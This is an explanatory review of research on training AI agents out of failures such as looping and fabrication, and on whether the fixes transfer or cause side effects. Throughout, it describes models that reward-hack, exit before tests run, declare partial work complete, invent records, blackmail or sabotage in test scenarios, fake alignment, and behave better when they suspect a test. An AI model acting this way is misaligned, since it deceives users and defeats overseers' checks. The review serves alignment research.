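Most of this training rewarded only success, so it wasn't a narrow fix, but Yao and colleagues added a penalty aimed at repetition. It applied to a step if its command and its result both closely resembled those of an earlier step. Two texts counted as close if they shared more than 80% of their combined distinct elements, which catches near-repeats that *DeLoop*'s exact match would miss. The penalty made repetition rarer and raised the average score on four outside benchmarks. A bonus for checking the work before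 finishing made agents check more but didn't improve their scores, even though agents that checked their work had previously succeeded more often.

The way Yao and colleagues apply the penalty is worth copying. They subtract it after comparing each session with its group, so unlike the log check in the earlier GRPO example, it doesn't raise the advantage of a session that quits.

### Variety with the amount of data held equal

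Broad training sets are usually also large, so it is hard to tell whether breadth or size helps. To separate the two, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on a narrow set of about 13,600 sessions, drawn mainly from two sources, and another on a varied set of the same size, sampled at random from a wider collection of 78,000. The two models scored about equally after fine-tuning, but after identical reinforcement learning, the one fine-tuned on the varied set was substantially better.

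A developer who compared the models after the first stage would have seen no reason to prefer the varied data. Yao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only combine skills the model already has, so a gap in those skills shows up later.

In another experiment, researchers gave further training to an agent that had been narrowly fine-tuned. Half the reward was for the share of checks passed and half was for passing all of them, so an agent that passed four of five checks and stopped could collect 0.4 points. The agent's training reward rose, as did its score on held-out tasks of the same kind, but its results on other benchmarks got worse. Its replies grew shorter, and the researchers concluded from its sessions that it had learned to satisfy some of the checks and then declare the task complete.

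That training would have looked successful in a test on new instances. When it started from the full varied set, the same reinforcement learning also improved results on other benchmarks. But this time the varied set was nearly six times as large as the narrow one, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the protection came from variety rather than size.

### Ten failures and their held-out tests

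Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested targeted training more broadly in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, also published under the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods against ten known failures, one at a time. Each method trained a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about half an hour on one graphics processor.

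The agents tried to raise the score on three to five benchmarks for each failure. For a single benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that doesn't improve on one benchmark scores zero, however well it does on the others. If a method closes 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.43 but the geometric mean is 0.33. The geometric mean therefore favors methods that work on several versions of a failure.

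For each failure, the researchers kept one further test hidden from the agents:

| Failure | Hidden test |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy: giving in to a user's mistaken belief | False premises, with the user pushing back over several turns |
| Jailbreaks: obeying a disguised harmful request | An unseen family of disguises and a different grader |
| Prompt injection: obeying instructions hidden in data | An agent using tools |
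| Power seeking: harmful or covert grabs for advantage | Unseen games from a benchmark used in training |
| Deception: stating a known falsehood under pressure | Different incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination: claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias: letting a person's group shape the text | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation: misusing personal information | European data-protection cases from a benchmark used in training |
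| Reward hacking: serving a stand-in for the real goal | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
| Concealing uncertainty: confident answers without knowledge | Science questions |

The top-scoring method for each failure beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The power-seeking and privacy tests are only mild tests of whether a fix carries over, because they are new parts of familiar benchmarks. The prompt-injection test is the most relevant to agents because it moves the problem from text into tool use.

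Chen, Wen and Kirchner then used the hidden tests to choose one strong method per failure for two further checks. First, they repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains held, so the training method also worked on larger models. Second, they used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations to provoke the failure and then judges the target model's replies. The trained models did better on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. These audits are the cleanest evidence in the study because they were not used to select the methods.

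When the agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. This supports measuring a failure in several ways before training against it, which few of the studies of looping or giving up have done.

Five turns is short for an agent, though, and the ten failures don't include thrashing or surrender. Hallucination, deception and concealed uncertainty overlap with fabrication, but the paper doesn't test what an agent reports after sixty steps of failed downloads. It also doesn't test whether the gains survive later reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally undergo. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that harder failures may appear only in work that lasts for days, where every experiment is slow and expensive.

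### Teaching the reason as well as the action

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) gives the clearest example of a fix that worked mostly on scenarios like those used in training. In fictional test scenarios, Claude models from the previous year had sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged a rival system. The Anthropic team wrote thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model behaved well.

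| Training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
|---|---|
| None of this kind | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last row used 3 million tokens of training text, compared with 85 million in the row above it, and the situation was quite different because a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Yet the model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

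Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good actions can work better than demonstrating the actions alone. The quality of the answers also mattered. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour rose back to 19%.

They also found that training on documents about those principles improved behaviour, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. This gives some evidence on the question Chen, Wen and Kirchner left open, though the later training encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the fix. Training that rewards speed or solved tasks might gradually undo the improvement.

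It is uncertain how much of this applies to stuck agents. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, but see blackmail as a symptom of a broader one. Repeating a call because the summary omitted it looks like a narrow problem, while inventing records looks more like a broader one. To prevent invented records, examples that explain why a reader needs to know where a number came from may therefore transfer better than examples of correct reports, though nobody in these studies tried this.

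### When the model notices the test

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a related experiment, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason from written principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations that were unlike the training and covered more than 180 environments.

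The researchers could not rule out that test awareness explained part of this apparently excellent transfer. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert action.

Evaluation awareness can be mistaken for transfer. Suppose an agent fabricates in 20% of hard sessions when it thinks the work is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of evaluation sessions, the measured rate is 4%. A new set of tasks, with new tools in a new harness, will also give 4% if the agent suspects a test equally often. In real use, where it might suspect a test in 10% of sessions, the rate would be 18%. Testing at a further grade of transfer doesn't solve this problem if the agent can still recognise the sessions as tests.

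Chen, Wen and Kirchner guarded against this when they had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 against all ten failures. They rejected methods that made the model more aware of being evaluated. The trained model scored 65% in the Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. But Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that score, so the audit was not an independent check.

Recent evidence suggests that a model can do well in audits and still have serious problems. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a misconfigured security exercise with no permitted solution. A locked mirror with no password and no third source puts an agent in the same position.

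The confound probably matters less for loops than for fabrication. An agent that repeats a call because the record of it is gone is unlikely to behave differently in a test, but an agent that fabricates may have some idea of what a grader is looking for.

### What seems to decide transfer

Varied training has the best support as a way to make a fix carry over to new tasks. Yao and colleagues tested it with the amount of data held equal, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that optimising against a single benchmark didn't generalise. Even superficial variety can help. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to ordinary chat training, behaviour in the agentic test scenarios improved faster, though the model never needed to use the tools. None of these experiments varied the training for a fix against looping, fabrication or surrender. *DeLoop*'s mixed training set comes closest, but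 it was larger as well as more varied.

A detector that works the same way everywhere should also help, because the model is then trained consistently. This is mostly an inference, since no study compared such a detector with an inconsistent one while keeping the rest of the training fixed. Yao and colleagues found faults in more than 60% of the synthetic tasks they audited, often in the checks that determine whether an agent has succeeded. Training on the filtered tasks, fewer than 30% of the original set, gave gains that were on average 106% larger on one outside benchmark and 30% larger on another. Accurate checks therefore probably matter, although the filter also removed tasks that GPT-5.4 couldn't solve in two attempts.

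The third likely factor is whether the alternative action is available on every task. An agent can always admit failure, but it can use a mirror only if one exists, so honesty should transfer more easily than persistence. This too is an inference, and GPT-5's weak result on AbstentionBench, despite its honesty training, is a reason for caution. An agent also has to recognize when it needs to give an honest answer.

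A fairly small experiment could test whether a fix carries over to new tasks. One agent would train only on failed downloads where a mirror is available, and another on an equal number of varied obstacles, including failed compilers, missing permissions and tasks with no solution. Both would then face an obstacle that neither had seen, early in some sessions and after several compactions in others. Some tests would use an impossible version of the obstacle, to detect an agent that had merely learned never to stop.

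## What a fix does to behaviour it did not target

A fix can replace one failure with a worse one. An agent that has learned not to repeat a request to a weather server that is down still has to handle the missing records. If it starts inventing them, a developer who counts only repeated requests won't notice. Training can also change behaviour unrelated to the failure it targets. In one well-known case, models fine-tuned on insecure code began giving dangerous medical advice.

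### Where the probability goes

The argument for displacement, in which a suppressed failure gives way to a different one, has three premises:

1. A stuck agent must do something. The harness asks for the next action, and even giving up is an action.
2. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. If one becomes less likely, the others together become more likely.
3. Which of the others gains depends on whether the training or the rule supplies a better action.

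If these are true, a fix that only forbids a response will lead to other failures in at least some of the cases where the agent would have given that response, unless the agent already strongly tends to do the right thing.

Suppose the temperature agent has just received its second error from the archive, and the mirror works. The table gives invented probabilities for five responses, before and after a fix that suppresses repetition. The fix takes 40 percentage points from repetition. In one case these are spread evenly over the other four responses, and in the other they all go to using the mirror.

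| Response | Before | After, spread evenly | After, moved to the mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request | 44% | 4% | 4% |
| Repairs something that isn't broken | 16% | 26% | 16% |
| Gives up | 14% | 24% | 14% |
| Invents the records | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Rereads the README and uses the mirror | 16% | 26% | 56% |

Repetition falls equally in both cases, and the success rate improves in both. The even spread also doubles the rate of invented records, though it might look like a modest improvement on the first two measures. If a real trend is worth 1 point to the user, an invented one that the user believes is worth −3, and the other outcomes are worth 0, the even spread lowers the average session's score from −0.14 to −0.34. Supplying the mirror as the alternative raises it to 0.26.

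An even spread is a convenient assumption. If training made repeating less likely but left the relative likelihoods of the other responses unchanged, each of those responses would become about 1.7 times as likely (0.96/0.56). Invention would rise to 17% and use of the mirror to 27%. A bare prohibition therefore helps most when the agent was already fairly likely to do the right thing. This may be one reason why loop training in *DeLoop* raised the success rates of the larger models but hardly changed that of Qwen3-8B.

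The direct evidence for displacement comes from the same study, where an agent trained not to loop became much more likely to submit an answer and finish. Lee and Choi also saw some agents claim success too early after the harness blocked their loops.

### Where the argument fails

The first premise applies only to an agent that is already stuck, so the argument doesn't cover fixes that prevent agents from getting stuck. Two such fixes are keeping the record of the latest call in the context and correcting a note that wrongly forbids the agent to ask for help. Suppose an agent gets stuck in half of its sessions and invents records in 10% of those, or 5% of all sessions. If the harness then preserves the mirror's address through compaction, and the agent gets stuck in only a fifth of its sessions, it invents records in 2% of all sessions. The agent still reacts to being stuck in the same way,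 but every failure that results from being stuck has become rarer in the same proportion. Developers should therefore look for this kind of fix first, although they can't anticipate every obstacle.

The second premise is simple arithmetic for a single step, but a session has many steps. An agent can send fourteen requests and then invent the records anyway. Stopping the loop at the second request might only make the agent invent them sooner, or it might prevent the fabrication if a long history of failure is part of the cause. To find out, a developer has to compare whole sessions as well as single steps.

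The responses may also share a cause. An agent that wrongly believes no other source exists might give up in one session and fabricate in the next, and correcting the belief would reduce both failures. The shared cause could also be a more general tendency, such as prioritising the appearance of success over actual success. Training that strengthened or weakened that tendency would change behaviour in many situations, including some that look nothing like the training data.

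### A narrow lesson that spread

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' answers to questions unrelated to programming then included praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

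A control experiment suggests that the code's meaning in context mattered. Other models were trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that an assistant with no bad intentions could have written the code when the request gave such a purpose, but not when it didn't.

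Narrow training data can change unrelated behaviour even when the data is harmless. Shepard and Albrecht mention a later experiment in which a model learned to use archaic names for bird species. It then answered unrelated questions as though it lived in the 19th century, and cited the telegraph as a recent invention.

The effect is real but less universal than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It also appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs that showed it, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. When training a narrow fix, it is therefore useful to stop once the target behaviour stops improving, because further training can only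 change other things.

Researchers still disagree about what causes broad misalignment, according to the review in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). One theory is that the training strengthens a bad persona that the model had already learned to represent from its original training text. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which supports this theory, researchers removed a small set of internal directions from the model's activity during fine-tuning, and broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of responses to zero.

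Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona theory. They took 822 prompts and measured how far each was from the training data, using the model's internal representations before fine-tuning:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the prompt and the average training prompt

The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Misalignment also fell by about half on average when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, with the same content. If training had changed the model's whole character, misalignment should not depend so much on format or similarity to the training data.

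Surface features can mislead researchers as well as models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost immediately, but that differences in response length largely explained the apparent effect.

Both theories have similar practical implications for a narrow fix. If effects are strongest near the training data, a developer who trains an agent against loops should first look for side effects in other sessions where the agent is stuck, since these most resemble the training sessions. Displacement would also appear there.

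### Does good behaviour spread too?

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested how training affects behaviour it does not target in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a study at OpenAI. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations and rewarded good conduct in them. They gave a second model the same amount of ordinary training.

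The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and 14 of those gains were statistically significant. It did significantly worse on one. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain that still leaves a lot of cheating. A measure of general misalignment improved only slightly, and that change could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that the effects of beneficial training can spread across subjects. It is weaker evidence about fixes that target a single behaviour, such as a penalty for repeated tool calls, because the training dataset was narrow in subject but covered fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm.

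Kutasov and colleagues trained on test-like scenarios, which was closer to a narrow fix, and the benefit hardly extended to other situations. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere. The two studies used different models and methods, so they don't establish why the results differed, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't expect correcting one habit to improve the rest of an agent's conduct.

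### Cheating that spread in production training

Betley and colleagues used deliberately bad examples. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that flawed rewards could have a similar effect. They trained a model on coding environments from the company's production training in which it could pass the tests without solving the problem. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned.

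In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in a smaller and more open experiment. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and told it about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so nearly every time by the end of training. The researchers then tested the models in unrelated situations. In one, a trading assistant could gain influence by inventing a legal violation and blaming it on a colleague.

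Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never did. Training in an environment repaired so that cheating no longer worked didn't produce misalignment either.

Ending a program before its tests run and reporting success is very close to fabrication. If a grader rewards an agent for inventing temperature records, the damage may therefore extend beyond false reports to situations where no data is missing. This is another reason to repair the grader before training against fabrication.

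### What later safety training left behind

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to repair the model with ordinary safety training, in which a model learns from human preferences between answers. The model then behaved better in chat-style tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same kind of gap in a simpler setting. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful, honest chat, then asked it ordinary questions both with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The instruction was meant to make the prompt resemble the code in the training data.

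| Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, with the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

The good data had hidden the problem without removing it. Training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code worked much better. Misalignment fell to 0.41% when the coding instruction was present, though this was still higher than without the instruction.

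Agents are particularly prone to this because their real work often looks like their training. The temperature agent might do well in a short conversation about honesty, but fall back on what it learned from badly graded sessions when it sees the error messages and tool descriptions of an actual failed download. Tests for side effects should include those cues.

### Why permission can limit the damage

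Inoculation prompting is a remedy in which the training prompt permits or requests the bad behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give the example of training data containing code that passes only the supplied tests. The trainer adds a request for such code to the training prompts, then leaves the request out when people use the model. The model learns less of the bad habit and keeps most of the useful skill. A parallel paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that adding a single system prompt to the training data can limit side effects.

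There are two plausible explanations, and both may be right. The first is that an assistant that cheats when its instructions allow it hasn't done anything wrong, so training on the session doesn't teach the model to be more deceptive elsewhere. The second is that if the prompt already makes the model behave badly, training on bad behaviour changes the weights little, and little of the effect remains once the prompt is gone. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which elicited the behaviour more strongly before training also protected better against it, which fits the second explanation.

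Inoculation was the most reliable remedy tested in Anthropic's study. In Jose and Stastny's replication, one version of the prompt told the model that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The inoculated models still learned to cheat, but they scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to. Another replication, which Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit, so the method's effect may depend on the model or the set-up.

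Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same permission in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, then ran the reinforcement learning without an inoculating prompt. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. After learning to cheat, however, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model, where higher is worse. This suggests that a model's stated beliefs are a poor guide to what it will learn from later training.

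*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that inoculation can also hinder learning of the behaviour the trainer wants, and that the unwanted behaviour can still appear under unrelated prompts. For example, Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with a prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The model later gave misaligned answers when a system prompt described it as a truth-seeking AI. In a separate experiment, training on the model's own responses reduced such effects but didn't remove them.

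### Rules that stay in the prompt during training

Developers usually leave an agent's normal instructions in the prompt during training, including any rules against fabrication. The inoculation results suggest that those rules affect what the training teaches. The table applies this reasoning to the temperature agent by inference, since none of these studies trained an agent on failed downloads.

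| The training prompt | What the grader rewards | What the agent may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids invented records | Invented records that it failed to detect | Breaking an explicit rule pays |
| Permits placeholder records | Placeholder records | To use them when permitted |
| Forbids invented records | An honest report of failure | To be honest when told to be |
| Presses for a trend at any cost | An honest report of failure | To be honest even under pressure |

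The first row, adding a stern rule while the grader still rewards violations, is the worst. It may teach a worse lesson than having no rule, because the grader then rewards disobedience as well as a false result. Permitting the behaviour makes it less significant, but the agent still practises making up records, which the developer didn't want, so it would be better to fix the grader.

The last two rows apply the logic of inoculation in reverse. If a prompt can explain away bad behaviour, it can also explain away good behaviour. To create training examples, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions about ethics and honesty to the prompt to get better responses from the model, then deleted the instructions before training so that the model had to learn to respond that way without them. They also report that training was more effective when they placed a prompt about stopping at nothing before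 well-behaved responses.

A developer could do the same with a rule about the README. The agent would follow the rule while producing the training sessions, and the trainer would remove it from those sessions before updating the weights. Testing the trained agent with and without the rule would then show whether it still needed the rule to behave that way.

### Specific rules or general dispositions

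*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's 2026 description of the character and values it wants its models to have, makes a broader case against relying on narrow rules. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't serve the person. A model trained to follow this rule might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than meeting the person's needs, and act on that conclusion in other situations. Anthropic therefore prefers to cultivate judgement and to explain the rules it does impose.

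Training stuck agents not to repeat themselves raises a similar worry. Suppose a trainer penalises every repeated request, including sensible retries while a server restarts. The agent could learn only to repeat itself less, but it could also learn that a tidy session matters more than the user's data, which would encourage it to stop early and gloss over gaps in its report.

Anthropic acknowledges that explicit rules have advantages. People can predict what a rule requires and easily identify violations, they don't have to trust the model's good sense, and it is harder to talk a model out of a firm rule. A program can count requests after the third error, but deciding whether an agent used good judgement about retrying takes a careful reader, and careful readers disagree. Anthropic favours firm rules when mistakes would have severe consequences or when individual judgement isn't reliable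 enough. The second condition arguably applies to a stuck agent, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom recognised that a session was beyond recovery.

The evidence supports part of Anthropic's argument. The emergent misalignment and bird-name results show that narrow training can have broad effects, and the control experiment with educational requests shows that the implied reason for an action matters. But writing insecure code for an unsuspecting user is much worse than recommending a therapist too often, and Anthropic presents its example as a risk, not a measured effect. If Li and colleagues are right, the broad effects may come from similarity to the training data rather than from a new self-image, although training on a bad rule could still affect behaviour in similar situations.

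Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found that a model's rank on one alignment test only weakly predicted its rank on another. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.107, which is more than chance would produce, but it should be higher if one general disposition governed most of a model's conduct. A developer who trains a good general character therefore still has to test each behaviour separately.

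The case for rules has a gap too, because counting violations doesn't prevent them, as the study of everyday coding sessions showed.

### Reasons, examples and conflicting rewards

The best evidence for teaching reasons is still the experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, in which examples that explained the good choice worked much better than examples that only showed it. Dataset size doesn't explain the gap, because the results were similar when they repeated some of the comparisons with every dataset cut to 8,000 sessions. The reasons were in the text addressed to the user, not in a hidden chain of thought. But the explained examples also came from better prompts, so the reasons may explain only part of the gap.

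Teaching principles through documents is less dependable. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional shipping company whose charter has seven rules, then fine-tuned the models on examples that demonstrated five of them. On the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air made the right choice 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the documents. Gemma 3 27B improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them.

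A second experiment tested what happens when rewards and principles conflict. The fine-tuning examples now fitted both the charter and a simple wish to maximise profit. The model trained on the charter followed it in 90% of later cases where the two motives conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

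The 2% of examples could have this effect because the other 98% gave the model no reason to prefer either motive. All of the examples that distinguished the two motives favoured profit.

Agent training may often have the same structure. When the archive works, an honest agent and one that only wants a high score both download the records and fit the trend, so thousands of successful sessions are little evidence of why the agent behaves well. The two behave differently only in the few sessions where the agent is stuck. If the grader rewards invented records in those sessions, a few such mistakes could outweigh a great deal of text about honesty. The shipping company is an artificial case, and Baines and colleagues warn that their methods may differ from those of the leading AI companies. But Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their own methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments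 that reward cheating.

A developer can use reasons to train an agent and rules to audit it. The temperature agent could learn from examples that show it finding the mirror and explain why an invented trend would harm the user. The developer could still count requests after the third error, without making the count part of the reward. The rule would then remain useful for auditing, and the agent would have no incentive to satisfy it at the user's expense.
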